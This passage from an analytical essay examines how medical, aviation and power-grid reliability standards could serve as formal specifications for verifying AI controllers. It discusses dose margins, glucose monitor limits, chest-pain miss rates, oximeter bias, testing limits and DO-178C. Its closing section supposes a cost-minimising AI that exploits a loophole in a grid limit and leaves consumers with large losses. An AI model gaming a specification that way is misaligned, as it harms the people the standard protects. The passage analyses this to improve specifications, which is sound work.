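RfD is the reference dose, which is meant to be unlikely to put people at appreciable risk. U_A accounts for differences between animals and humans, and U_H accounts for unusually sensitive people. Both are commonly 10. The other divisors allow for short studies, missing data and anything else the assessor thinks relevant. The formula shows the assessor's choices, but it does not specify how unlikely appreciable risk must be.

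A dose margin is very easy to write as a formal specification. For the drug in the example it is:

G ( dose ≤ 0.56 mg/kg )

A verifier could prove that the dose stays within the limit without modeling the patient, because the AI chooses the dose directly. But without a patient model, the proof would establish nothing about the probability of harm. The limit also depends on how the laboratory designed its tests. If a dose injures one animal in ten, a group of ten will show no injuries about 35 percent of the time. A smaller study is therefore more likely to miss the injury and produce a higher no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), which loosens the limit.

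In March 2006, six volunteers in a London trial received TGN1412, an antibody that acts on the immune system, and all six developed organ failure despite a large dose margin. Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg/kg, which converts to a human equivalent of about 16 mg/kg and a starting dose of 1.6 mg/kg. The trial used 0.1 mg/kg, a sixteenth of that starting dose, so a verifier would have certified it. However, the antibody activated human immune cells in a way it had not activated monkey cells. European regulators later advised developers of such drugs to start from the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect, which depends on how the drug works in people rather than on what animals can survive.

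The margin also covers only the first dose. Doctors raise the dose in later groups of volunteers while watching for side effects, and an AI that treats patients would have to give doses large enough to work.

### Accuracy limits for glucose monitors

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to control their blood glucose. Too much insulin can cause seizures, unconsciousness and death, while too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids. Many patients wear a continuous glucose monitor, a small sensor under the skin that typically sends a reading every five minutes. In an automated system, a controller uses the readings to calculate insulin doses and a pump delivers them.

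The FDA's requirements for these sensors are in *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022), which added section 862.1355 to the federal regulations. Manufacturers must compare sensor readings with laboratory measurements of blood taken at the same time. The main limits for adults are as follows, with glucose in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL):

| Sensor reading | Smaller error | Share that must be within it | Larger error | Share that must be within it |
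|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | 15 mg/dL | More than 85% | 40 mg/dL | More than 98% |
| 70 to 180 | 15% | More than 70% | 40% | More than 99% |
| Above 180 | 15% | More than 80% | 40% | More than 99% |

The manufacturer has to show each of these with 95 percent confidence, so the study result must be somewhat better than the limit. With 1,000 independent readings below 70, for example, about 87 percent would have to be within 15 mg/dL of the blood value. The FDA also allows no sensor readings below 70 when the blood value is above 180, and none above 180 when the blood value is below 70.

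Let m be the sensor reading and g the patient's blood glucose at the same moment. The first limit in the table then becomes:

P( |m − g| ≤ 15, given that m < 70 ) > 0.85

The outright ban becomes G ¬( m < 70 and g > 180 ), where ¬ means "not". A verifier would have to prove that the error is impossible, whereas a manufacturer meets the ban by having no such errors in the clinical study. A study with none in 1,000 low readings is still compatible with a true rate of about 3 in 1,000.

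The formula selects cases by the sensor's reading, but the danger depends on the patient's actual glucose. Suppose the true value is 60, low enough to need treatment, and the sensor reads 80. That reading falls in the middle row of the table, where up to about 30 percent of readings may be off by more than 15 percent. Its error is 33 percent, which is within the 40 percent limit. If only 3 percent of readings come from patients whose glucose is truly low, a sensor could miss most of those lows this way and still meet every limit in the table. The FDA requires the label to report how often the sensor misses an alert, but it sets no maximum.

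Even a permitted error can cause serious harm if a controller acts on it. Suppose a patient's glucose is 180 mg/dL, the sensor reads 250 and the target is 110. If one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, the dose based on the reading is (250 − 110) / 50 = 2.8 units. That dose lowers the patient's actual glucose from 180 to 40, which is dangerously low. The sensor's error was 39 percent, within the larger limit. Real controllers usually give insulin gradually and check new readings, so one bad reading seldom has such an effect, but a long run of them might. An error rate of 1 percent could mean about three isolated errors a day or three continuous hours of errors every two weeks, and the limits do not distinguish between these patterns.

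The controller has a separate regulation, section 862.1356, which the FDA published in *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022). The regulation sets no numerical limit on harm or dosing errors. The manufacturer must provide clinical data showing performance that is "appropriate, as determined by FDA", a phrase that occurs ten times in the requirements. The label must report how many study patients had severe low glucose or ketoacidosis. The controller may normally take readings only from sensors that meet the accuracy limits, and it must keep operating safely when it receives data outside the specified range.

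The numerical limits therefore apply to the sensor, while FDA reviewers judge the controller, which makes the decisions that can kill a patient. An AI developer could adopt the sensor limits but not the reviewers' judgement. The FDA first made that judgement in 2019 for Tandem's Control-IQ controller, and later products can gain clearance by showing equivalence to an earlier one.

Researchers who verify insulin controllers have had to write their own definitions of safety. In *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model*, Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2017) studied a simple controller that switches between preset rates of insulin delivery. They combined it with a mathematical model that uses up to nine changing quantities to describe how the body handles glucose and insulin. They then calculated every state that the patient and controller could reach over 12 hours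 to verify that glucose stayed within a safe range overnight.

Shmarov, Paoletti and colleagues (2017) came closer to a probabilistic standard in *SMT-Based Synthesis of Safe and Robust PID Controllers for Stochastic Hybrid Systems*. They searched for controller settings that kept the probability of reaching an unsafe glucose level within a limit when the patient ate large meals of random size. This requirement has the same form as the formula for the pressure vessel. Both projects prove their results for a model of a patient, but a real patient may also exercise, fall ill or have a failing sensor. The researchers chose the permitted probability themselves because the FDA has not published one.

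### The 1 percent miss rate

Chest pain brings more than seven million people a year to American emergency departments, and as few as 10 percent of them have acute coronary syndrome (Weinstock, Finnerty and Pallaci, 2019, *Time to Move On*). The syndrome includes heart attacks and other sudden reductions in blood flow to the heart. Tests cannot rule it out completely, so doctors send home some patients who will soon have a major adverse cardiac event (MACE), usually defined as death, a heart attack or a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart within 30 days.

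Than, Herbert and colleagues (2013), in *What is an acceptable risk of major adverse cardiac event*, surveyed clinicians about how large a risk they would tolerate after discharge. Weinstock, Pallaci and colleagues (2021), in *Most Clinicians Are Still Not Comfortable Sending Chest Pain Patients Home*, asked attendees at a 2018 emergency medicine conference in Las Vegas the final question from that survey. Of the 509 who answered, 47 percent would accept a miss rate of only 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. Another 29 percent would accept a rate of 1 or 2 percent, so the highest of these rates is 200 times the lowest.

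Later that year the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) issued a policy stating that most patients and providers would agree to a miss rate of 1 to 2 percent. Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues (2022), in *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event*, repeated the survey at the 2021 conference and found that the policy had not changed opinions. Half of the 126 respondents still accepted no more than 1 miss in 1,000, and 31 percent accepted 1 to 2 percent, which Samuels and colleagues describe as similar to the results of Than and colleagues. Both conference surveys relied on volunteers, so they are a poor guide to the views of the whole profession. Samuels and colleagues also suspect that the word "missed" made respondents think of lawsuits.

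Other groups of doctors gave different answers:

- Emergency physicians at two Boston hospitals put the acceptable rate between 1 and 5 percent, with a narrow majority choosing 1 to 2 percent, according to MDedge's *Discharge Error Rate for Chest Pain*.
- Dutch general practitioners would aim for 0.1 to 1 percent, according to *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*.
- In a Canadian survey by MacGougan, 94 percent of emergency physicians would find a discharge rule useful if it did not raise the existing rate of missed heart attacks, which the survey put at 2 percent.

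The Canadian question treats current practice as acceptable, much as the designers of the aviation standard did with the existing accident rate.

There is also a calculated figure. A test finds some disease, but it also produces false alarms that lead to unnecessary treatment. Pauker and Kassirer, two physicians, worked out the probability of disease at which the benefits of testing equal its harms:

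threshold = (f × R + r) / (f × R + s × B)

Here f is the share of healthy patients who test positive, s is the share of sick patients who test positive, R is the harm of treating a healthy patient, r is the harm of the test, and B is the benefit of treating a sick patient. *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching* used this method for chest pain and got 2.0 percent.

With invented values of f = 0.15, s = 0.85, R = 0.1, r = 0.003 and B = 1, the threshold is 2.1 percent. Doubling B, the value of treating a sick patient, lowers it to about 1 percent. As with the value of lost load in electricity, someone has to decide how bad one harm is compared with another.

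A slide in Tomaszewski's *ACEP Clinical Policy* lists four miss rates: the 0 percent doctors want, the 1 percent they accept, the test threshold of roughly 2 percent, and the 5 percent some patients accept. *An international, stepped wedge, cluster-randomized trial investigating the 0/1-h algorithm*, which reports a trial in Asia, cited both the 1 percent from a survey and the calculated 2 percent. It allowed a new protocol to be up to 1.5 percentage points worse than usual care, a margin it attributed to clinical judgement and the literature.

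The 1 percent figure became part of national guidance with Gulati's *2021 Chest Pain Guideline* (2021), from the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology. The guideline defines low-risk patients as those with less than a 1 percent risk of death or MACE within 30 days, and states that it is reasonable to send them home without urgent heart tests. It lists several ways to identify these patients, including blood tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. One reason it gives for sending them home is the lack of evidence that further testing within 30 days improves their outcomes. That reason does not show that 1 percent is the right threshold.

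### The miss rate as a specification

The guideline translates easily into the form used for the pressure vessel, with a discharged patient as the exposure unit:

P( MACE within 30 days, given that the AI sends the patient home ) ≤ 0.01

This version limits the average risk across all discharged patients, whereas the guideline describes the risk to an individual. Suppose an AI sends home 90 patients who each have a risk of 0.1 percent and ten who each have a risk of 9 percent. The average is 0.99 percent, so the AI passes, although a doctor following the guideline would have kept the ten for further tests. A closer translation would let the AI send a patient home only if that patient's risk is below 1 percent. The verifier would then need a world model that accurately predicts individual risk, which is much harder than estimating an average.

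The definition of MACE also affects the result. It can include a planned procedure on a narrowed artery, even if the patient had good follow-up care and came to no harm. In one study of a common risk score, such procedures made up 58 percent of the events. Weinstock and colleagues report that this study found MACE in 1.7 percent of low-risk patients, while a later one that counted only heart attacks and deaths found 0.4 percent. The studies also differed in their patients and blood tests, so the definition explains only part of the gap. An AI developer who adopted the 1 percent limit would still have to choose which events to count.

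Confusion about the exposure unit has already affected the debate. The traditional 2 percent miss rate comes from a study of 10,689 emergency patients that Pope and colleagues published in 2000. Of these patients, 889 had heart attacks, and the hospitals sent 19 of them home. That is 2.1 percent of the heart attacks but 0.18 percent of all patients. The two figures have different denominators, but Weinstock and colleagues treat the smaller one as a correction of the larger. The guideline's 1 percent is a share of the patients sent home, so comparing it with the traditional 2 percent makes modern practice look stricter than it is.

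The formula also leaves out harm to patients the AI admits to hospital. Weinstock and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 164 hospital patients suffers a preventable event that contributes to their death. At that rate, admitting 1,000 people with a cardiac risk of 0.1 percent would prevent at most one cardiac event and contribute to about six deaths. The estimate covers hospital patients in general, so it is probably much too high for people with mild chest pain. Still, an AI that admits everyone satisfies the formula, so a full specification would need a second limit on harm from unnecessary admissions.

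Machine-learning research has begun to use the same measure. *Patient Stratification for Improving Acute Chest Pain Management* describes a model trained on data that treated patients as low-risk if doctors had discharged them after short observation. To check this assumption, the researchers followed up 12,853 such visits and found MACE after 25 of them, or 0.2 percent. This rate, which measures the doctors' decisions rather than the model's, would meet the guideline but not the 0.1 percent limit that 47 percent of clinicians in Las Vegas wanted. The researchers thought that some of the heart attacks resulted from disease that had progressed after discharge rather than from a mistaken diagnosis, but the formula counts both.

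Doctors apply the limit with judgement. *Hospital Admission Despite Low-Risk History, Electrocardiogram, Age, Risk factors, and Troponin (HEART)* notes that they sometimes admit patients with low scores because of changing symptoms, other illnesses or circumstances at home. Under guidelines, risk scores are meant to support this judgement, not replace it. The safety record of patients discharged under the 1 percent rule therefore partly reflects doctors' decisions to override it, and an AI that applied the rule alone might do worse.

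### Pulse oximeters and unequal error

A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger. The FDA's 2013 guidance measures its accuracy by comparing readings (SpO2) with laboratory measurements of arterial blood (SaO2). For most finger sensors the limit is:

√( average of (SpO2 − SaO2)² ) ≤ 3 percentage points

Manufacturers could meet this limit in a study of ten healthy volunteers. At least two of them, or 15 percent of a larger group, had to have dark skin. The limit applied to all the readings together.

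Suppose 85 percent of the readings come from people with light skin, and their typical error by this measure is 2 points. The remaining readings can then have a typical error of 6.1 points before the device fails the accuracy test, because √(0.85 × 2² + 0.15 × 6.1²) is almost exactly 3. The formula also gives equal weight to readings that are too high and too low. A reading that is too low may lead to unnecessary oxygen, while one that is too high can hide a patient's need for it.

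Sjoding and colleagues measured that second kind of error in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020). They checked how often the arterial measurement was below 88 percent when the oximeter showed a reassuring 92 to 96 percent. At the University of Michigan, this happened in 11.7 percent of readings from Black patients and 3.6 percent from white patients. In a second group of patients from 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0 and 6.2 percent. Low oxygen therefore went undetected about three times as often in Black patients.

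The combined rate at Michigan was 5.3 percent. An AI that relied on these readings to adjust oxygen could meet a limit of 6 percent, even though the rate for Black patients was almost twice that. If Black patients had supplied only a tenth of the readings, the combined rate would have been 4.4 percent, with no improvement for anyone. A specification could instead require, for every group k:

P( SaO2 < 88, given that 92 ≤ SpO2 ≤ 96 and the patient is in group k ) ≤ p

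The accuracy standard doesn't specify the groups or the value of p, so someone would have to choose them. The world model would also need a separate distribution of sensor errors for each group. If it used the same distribution for everyone, the verifier could prove that the AI met the limit for every group while the real system exceeded it for some.

The FDA proposed a revision in draft guidance in January 2025, asking manufacturers to test each device on at least 150 people with a wide range of skin tones and compare its performance across those tones. The draft covers oximeters for medical use, so it excludes many of the cheap ones sold as wellness products. These tests would provide much stronger evidence than a study of ten volunteers. But they would still measure errors in readings, and a hospital would have to work out separately how many patients go without oxygen as a result.

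### Staged supervision

A regulator could take a different approach to an AI that prescribes drugs. Suppose a state lets an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

This arrangement relies on supervision and a narrow range of permitted actions, not on a failure rate. A verifier could easily prove that the AI never prescribes anything outside the list. The physician judges whether a prescription suits the patient, and can notice problems that nobody thought to specify.

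The staged review can also produce evidence for a numerical limit, although not a very strict one. If physicians found no harmful prescriptions among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. After 500 patients with none, it could be as high as about 0.6 percent, which is low enough to support a limit of 1 percent like the one for chest pain. Acne creams seldom do serious harm, so the state can accept the risk of learning from the first few hundred patients. Physicians could not approve each dose from an insulin controller before the pump delivers it, because the controller changes the dose every few minutes.

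## Whether a proof can reach the inherited number

A developer who inherits aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours has to show that an AI meets it. Testing would take hundreds of thousands of years. A proof takes much less time, but it depends on a world model that may be wrong.

### What failure-free hours can show

Suppose a controller fails at a constant rate of r per hour and runs for n hours in a test without failing. The probability of such a clean run is e^(−rn). With 95 percent confidence, the test rules out any rate that would have made the clean run less than 5 percent likely. The highest remaining rate satisfies:

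e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also works for patients or demands instead of hours, which is why 100 acne prescriptions without harm left a possible rate of 3 percent. For the limits in earlier sections, it gives:

| Limit | Failure-free experience needed | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of chest-pain patients sent home | 300 patients | 30 days of follow-up after the last one |
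| The AI leaves the battery empty on 0.88 percent of evenings | 341 evenings | 11 months |
| The AI fails on 1 in 10,000 demands at the chemical plant | 30,000 demands | 300,000 years at the plant, or three weeks on a test bench that simulates one a minute |
| 1 catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years |

Testing can therefore reach some inherited standards. But the aviation limit requires 3 billion test hours, which would take 1,000 aircraft flying around the clock 342 years, and a single failure during the test would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours.

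Two papers from 1993 made this case for software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten the process enough, because the remaining bugs are rarer and take longer to find. Extrapolating from six experimental programs, they estimated that finding the last bug that mattered would take 45,000 to 680,000 years.

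Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that an observer who knows only that a system has run for t₀ hours without a failure should put the probability of it surviving another t hours at t₀ / (t + t₀). This gives an even chance of a failure within the next t₀ hours. The observer would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours before expecting an even chance of a billion more.

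Faster computers have changed part of this argument. A thousand computers, each simulating flight at 1,000 times real speed, would cover 3 billion hours in about four months. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) accepts that such testing has become feasible, but notes that the doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the program that judges the results. A flight simulator is a world model, so a simulated test, like a proof, depends on the model's accuracy.

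### What a proof adds

A proof can cover every situation in the world model, including ones that would not come up in 342,000 years of testing. But Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may differ from the real product and surroundings. Designers of physical structures allow for such differences by building in extra strength, but software rarely has a quantity like load to which a designer could add a margin.

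Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of an imperfect model. Suppose a verifier proves that an AI satisfies its specification for n steps, and the probability that the world model is wrong is at most ε per step. The AI then satisfies the specification in the real world with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)^n

An aircraft controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps per hour. Even if the proof rules out catastrophe completely within the model, the guarantee for one real flight hour is only this strong:

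| Chance that the model is wrong, per step | Highest chance of catastrophe per hour | Compared with the aviation limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 3.5 in 100 | 35 million times higher |
| 1 in a billion | 3.6 in 100,000 | 36,000 times higher |
| 1 in a trillion | 3.6 in 100 million | 36 times higher |
| 2.8 in 100 trillion | 1 in a billion | Equal |

These are worst cases because the formula assumes that every error in the model leads to catastrophe, although most would not. If only one error in 1,000 led to catastrophe, the model could be wrong 1,000 times as often. But the developer would need evidence for that figure, and the proof provides none because it covers only what happens when the model is right.

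The rule of three also applies to evidence about the model. To show by observation alone that the model is wrong on at most 2.8 in 100 trillion steps, engineers would have to compare about 10¹⁴ predictions with reality and find no errors. At ten steps a second, that would take 342,000 years, as long as testing the controller directly.

Engineers have other reasons to trust a model, though. They have tested the laws of motion in countless other settings, and many projects can share one model of the atmosphere. They can also make the model more cautious. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest requiring the AI to be safe for a set of possible human behaviours, such as the range of pilot response times in the 737 MAX example, although fewer controllers will pass. They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

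Some modelling errors can't be expressed as a probability per step. If the modeller didn't know that ice can block two sensors at once, the model is wrong on every icy flight of every aircraft. An engineer who is 99 percent sure that the model has no such gap can claim only 99 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in a billion. This is weaker than claiming that the rate is below 1 in a billion, because there is a 1 percent chance that the model has a gap, in which case the rate could be anything.

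Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 for stating that confidence explicitly. In their view, good development practice and proofs of correctness are evidence that software has no faults at all, rather than evidence that imperfect software fails at some particular low rate. They call the probability that software has no faults its "probability of perfection". They also complained that nobody records how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. The FDA's limits for glucose sensors come with a required confidence of 95 percent. The formula for the aviation limit has no confidence term, so whoever inherits the limit also has to choose a confidence level.

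### Copies that fail together

Engineers often reach low failure rates by combining parts that they can test separately. If each of two components fails in 1 case in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in 1 case in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues give the examples of a car that detects objects with cameras, radar and lidar, and a group of AI models that screen for malicious inputs.

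Butler and Finelli show how much a system's failure rate can depend on whether its components fail independently. In their example, three teams each write a version of a program, and the system follows the majority. Each version gives a wrong answer once in a million runs, and the system runs once a second. The system fails about once in 100 million hours if the versions fail independently, but could fail as often as once in 100 hours if they don't.

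Testing cannot settle whether the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, the versions would fail together about once in 3 billion hours, but the real figure might be once in 10 million. A century of testing would probably show no joint failures in either case.

Experiments with less reliable programs have found that separately written versions do not fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 such versions of a program and ran them on a million inputs. Joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure suggests that the input is hard and that other versions may fail on it too. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random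 tenth of those and on nothing else. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. Two versions fail together on 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

Copies of one AI model are a more extreme case, since they make the same mistake whenever they receive the same input. Suppose a grid has 100 batteries, and each is empty on 1 percent of evenings because of an error by its controller. If the errors are independent, ten or more batteries are empty on the same evening about once in 36,000 years. If all the controllers run the same model and make the same error from the same weather forecast, all 100 batteries are empty together on three or four evenings a year, even though each battery is as reliable as before.

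A shared model also undermines the N−1 criterion, because it can remove a hundred batteries at once even though they count as 100 components. The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal also spread through a shared cause, as rising voltage made many generators disconnect.

In an aircraft fleet, a shared model changes how accidents cluster without changing the average rate. Ten thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulate 30 million flight hours annually. A limit of one catastrophe per billion flight hours allows this fleet to lose one aircraft every 33 years, or 100 aircraft on the same day every 3,300 years. Both outcomes meet the standard equally because the limit is set per flight hour. A developer who wanted to prevent the second would need to add a clause to the specification.

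Running models from several developers would help, but models trained on similar data may fail in the same situations. A backup of a different kind offers more protection. Littlewood and Strigini mention systems that pair a complex channel with one simple enough to have a real chance of containing no faults. Suppose the AI fails and needs the backup once in 10,000 hours, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the backup's design contains any fault. The probability of a joint failure from design faults is then at most 1 in 10 million per hour. The two figures can be multiplied because whether the backup contains a fault does not depend on which situation the AI encounters. A proof is especially useful for the backup, since a simple program is much easier to verify than a neural network.

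### How airliners became reliable

Accident records suggest that regulators' predictions about new airliners are usually right, even if nobody can demonstrate a rate of one in a billion in advance. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, argues that this accuracy comes from experience with earlier aircraft, not from the calculations. Regulators know how those aircraft performed, check that a new design changes little, and expect a similar result.

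Downer attributes the reliability itself to a combination of habits:

- Manufacturers keep designs stable. They introduced electronic flight controls and composite materials to airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades, even though both promised lower fuel costs.
- Airlines fly large numbers of similar aircraft, so rare faults eventually appear.
- Investigators trace each accident to its cause, and designers correct it. Two De Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954 because metal fatigue started at the corners of their square windows. Pressure tests had missed the problem, and airliners have had rounded windows since.

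These habits depend on one another. A lesson about one window design is useful only while later aircraft resemble the one that crashed.

Downer's test case is Concorde, where the one-in-a-billion figure originated. Its wings, alloys and cruising altitude were all new to airliners, so experience with earlier aircraft was a poor guide to it. Concorde made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash, in 2000. Downer considers that record an order of magnitude worse than that of conventional airliners. A single crash is weak evidence, since it is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 2 million and 1 in 9,000 flights.

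Nuclear reactors provide a second comparison. In 2011 there were only about 400, in many different designs, so their operating record could not confirm the predicted failure rates. Downer cites an estimate of one serious accident per 3,000 reactor-years, although the estimate depends on what counts as serious. This rate is about three times the 1 in 10,000 that Dalrymple gives as a common nuclear requirement.

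The calculations may still be useful. They make engineers look for single points of failure and shared power supplies, but no manufacturer has built a modern airliner without them, so nobody can measure their separate contribution. The Boeing 737 MAX fits Downer's account well. It belonged to a family of aircraft with decades of service, but that experience did not cover MCAS.

### An AI without a history

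The aviation number is believable because of aviation's operating record, which a new AI held to the same number doesn't have. Developers also replace AI models far more often than manufacturers replace aircraft. Retraining can change a network's response to any input, so the old version's failure-free hours may provide little evidence that the new one is reliable.

A good record with earlier products helps only slightly. Littlewood and Strigini argue that if a development method has met its reliability target in all n previous projects, an observer with no other information should put the probability that the next project succeeds at (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12. They add that engineers have no accepted way to measure whether two software products are similar enough for the comparison to hold.

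The best reply is that a developer can build up an operating history while limiting the damage from mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the AI in operation for signs that the world model is inaccurate. If any appear, a trustworthy backup takes over and brings the system to a safe state. The backup is needed because some systems cannot safely be switched off mid-task, such as the controller of a self-driving car on a motorway. The developer can also deploy the AI for a limited period and require a new verification before it continues.

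Suppose the world model is wrong once in a billion steps, which allowed 3.6 catastrophes per 100,000 hours in the earlier table. If the monitor misses 1 error in 100 and the backup fails 1 time in 1,000, the rate falls to about 4 per 10 million hours. That is about 90 times lower, but still 400 times the aviation limit. The monitor may also miss the errors that matter most, because its designers had to decide what an inaccurate model would look like.

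Littlewood and Strigini suggest a different kind of reply, which is to set looser requirements early in a system's life. If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year and none fails, a gradual introduction would support these bounds:

| Year | Aircraft | Total failure-free hours | Highest failure rate, at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 hours |
| 2 | 100 | 330,000 | 1 in 110,000 hours |
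| 3 | 1,000 | 3.3 million | 1 in 1.1 million hours |
| 4 | 10,000 | 33 million | 1 in 11 million hours |

The full fleet would then need almost another century to reach 3 billion hours. Expanding the fleet is also risky. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no other evidence should put the probability of a failure at about 10 in 11 each time the fleet grows tenfold. A proof helps because it gives the observer a reason to start with more confidence.

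The early stages should therefore use the AI where a failure does little harm. For instance, it could calculate commands while a pilot flies the aircraft, so that engineers can compare its commands with the pilot's. This carries almost no risk, but it cannot show how pilots and aircraft respond when the AI's commands take effect. Whoever approves the looser limit also has to decide how much risk early passengers may bear. Littlewood and Strigini consider this an advantage, because it presents the decision as social and political and doesn't claim more than the technical evidence can prove.

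### How aviation certifies software

Aviation regulators do not require manufacturers to show that software meets the one-in-a-billion limit. Manufacturers instead follow DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), which assigns software to a level based on the worst failure condition it could cause and lists objectives for the development process at each level.

| Level | Worst failure condition | Number of objectives |
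|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 |

Developers must, for example, trace each requirement to the code that implements it and test the code against that requirement. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A supplement, DO-333, lets developers use formal proofs in place of some tests. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting failure rates from development data. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the reason, which is that available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

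In Littlewood and Strigini's unkind summary of the approach in the standard's previous version, regulators demand a very low failure probability and, because nobody can prove it, accept another method that is insufficient. They see little hard evidence that the recommended practices produce such low rates. They also report that some practitioners they respect refuse to assign probabilities to design faults because they think doing so invites self-deception. Others have cited Littlewood and Strigini's own arguments to defend the standard.

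The service record is some evidence for the standard. Bloomfield and Rushby found no modern aircraft accident caused by a failure to verify software against its requirements. But that record covers conventional software that engineers wrote to detailed requirements.

Inheriting DO-178C's objectives would be closer to aviation practice than inheriting the one-in-a-billion limit, but the objectives don't fit neural networks well. The code that runs a network is mostly repeated multiplication and addition, so a handful of tests can exercise every line. But the network's behavior depends on its weights, which come from training data, and no engineer can trace an individual weight to a requirement. The FAA writes in *Technical Discipline*, its page on machine learning, that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

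### Machine-learning guidance in late 2026

European and American regulators are still working out what to use instead. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or work alongside them, and set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026, and by September the agency had not published its responses (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the framework to particular parts of aviation.

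The first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from a set of data, but not reinforcement learning. EASA addressed reinforcement learning in a draft concept paper in June 2026, along with advanced automation in which the human may be remote or absent. With nobody on board, a manufacturer could no longer assume that a pilot will correct the AI's mistakes.

The FAA set out its plans in the 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's repository, still describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence.

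America and Europe are also waiting for a joint standard from the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. Their joint committee has worked on machine learning since 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) describes the draft as a "process standard", the same general approach as DO-178C. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The committee's separate report on reinforcement learning, which researchers often use to train controllers for power grids, is due in June 2027.

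## What happens when an AI optimises against an inherited standard

Regulators wrote their reliability standards for people, who also follow the law, the customs of their profession and common sense. A grid operator who plans to an LOLE limit has licence conditions to meet and emergency plans that spare hospitals. The limit doesn't need to forbid leaving a charged battery idle while a town is dark, because an operator who did that would lose their job. An AI that minimises cost subject to a formal version of the same limit has no other constraints, so it may use any option the formula permits, including ones the regulator never considered.

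### Equal LOLE, unequal blackouts

Suppose a grid delivers 300 million MWh a year, about as much as Britain's, and an AI runs it under the British limit of 3 hours of shortfall a year. For 3 hours of the year, supply falls 5,000 MW short of demand. In those hours, the AI could import 4,800 MW of emergency power at £500 per MWh or import nothing.

| | Imports power | Imports nothing |
|---|---|---|
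| Hours of shortfall | 3 | 3 |
| Depth of each shortfall | 200 MW | 5,000 MW |
| Unserved energy | 600 MWh | 15,000 MWh |
| Cost of imports | £7.2 million | £0 |
| Loss to consumers, at £17,000 per MWh | £10.2 million | £255 million |

The imports shrink each shortfall but don't end it, so LOLE is 3 hours either way and a verifier would certify both policies. An AI that minimises operating costs chooses the second policy, which saves £7.2 million and costs consumers an extra £245 million.

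The AI would choose the imports if its costs included £17,000 for every megawatt-hour it failed to deliver. British officials used that value to derive the 3-hour limit, but a developer who inherits only the limit leaves out the value. If the AI can also choose when to use its three hours, it saves most by using them when electricity is most expensive. Those hours often fall on cold winter evenings, when people need heating and light.

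Either of two extra limits would rule out the second policy. One is Australia's limit on unserved energy, 0.002 percent of annual demand, which is 6,000 MWh on this grid. The other is a limit of 2,000 MW on the depth of any shortfall. The energy limit alone would still permit a one-hour shortfall of 6,000 MW, which is deeper than any in the table.

Real shortages differ in the same way. ESIG compares the power cuts in California in August 2020 with those in the American Southeast in December 2022. Both occurred over two days, lasting a total of six hours in California and seven in the Southeast. The unserved energy was 2,700 MWh in California and 40,000 MWh in the Southeast, where the figures combine several utilities.

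### What battery scheduling can change

Batteries let an AI trade the number of shortfall hours against their depth. In an example from ESIG, a battery holds 6 MWh during a shortage of 20 MWh. If the shortage lasts eight hours and peaks at 4 MW, the battery could leave any of these shortfalls:

| How the AI uses the battery | Shortfall in each hour (MW) | Hours of shortfall | Deepest |
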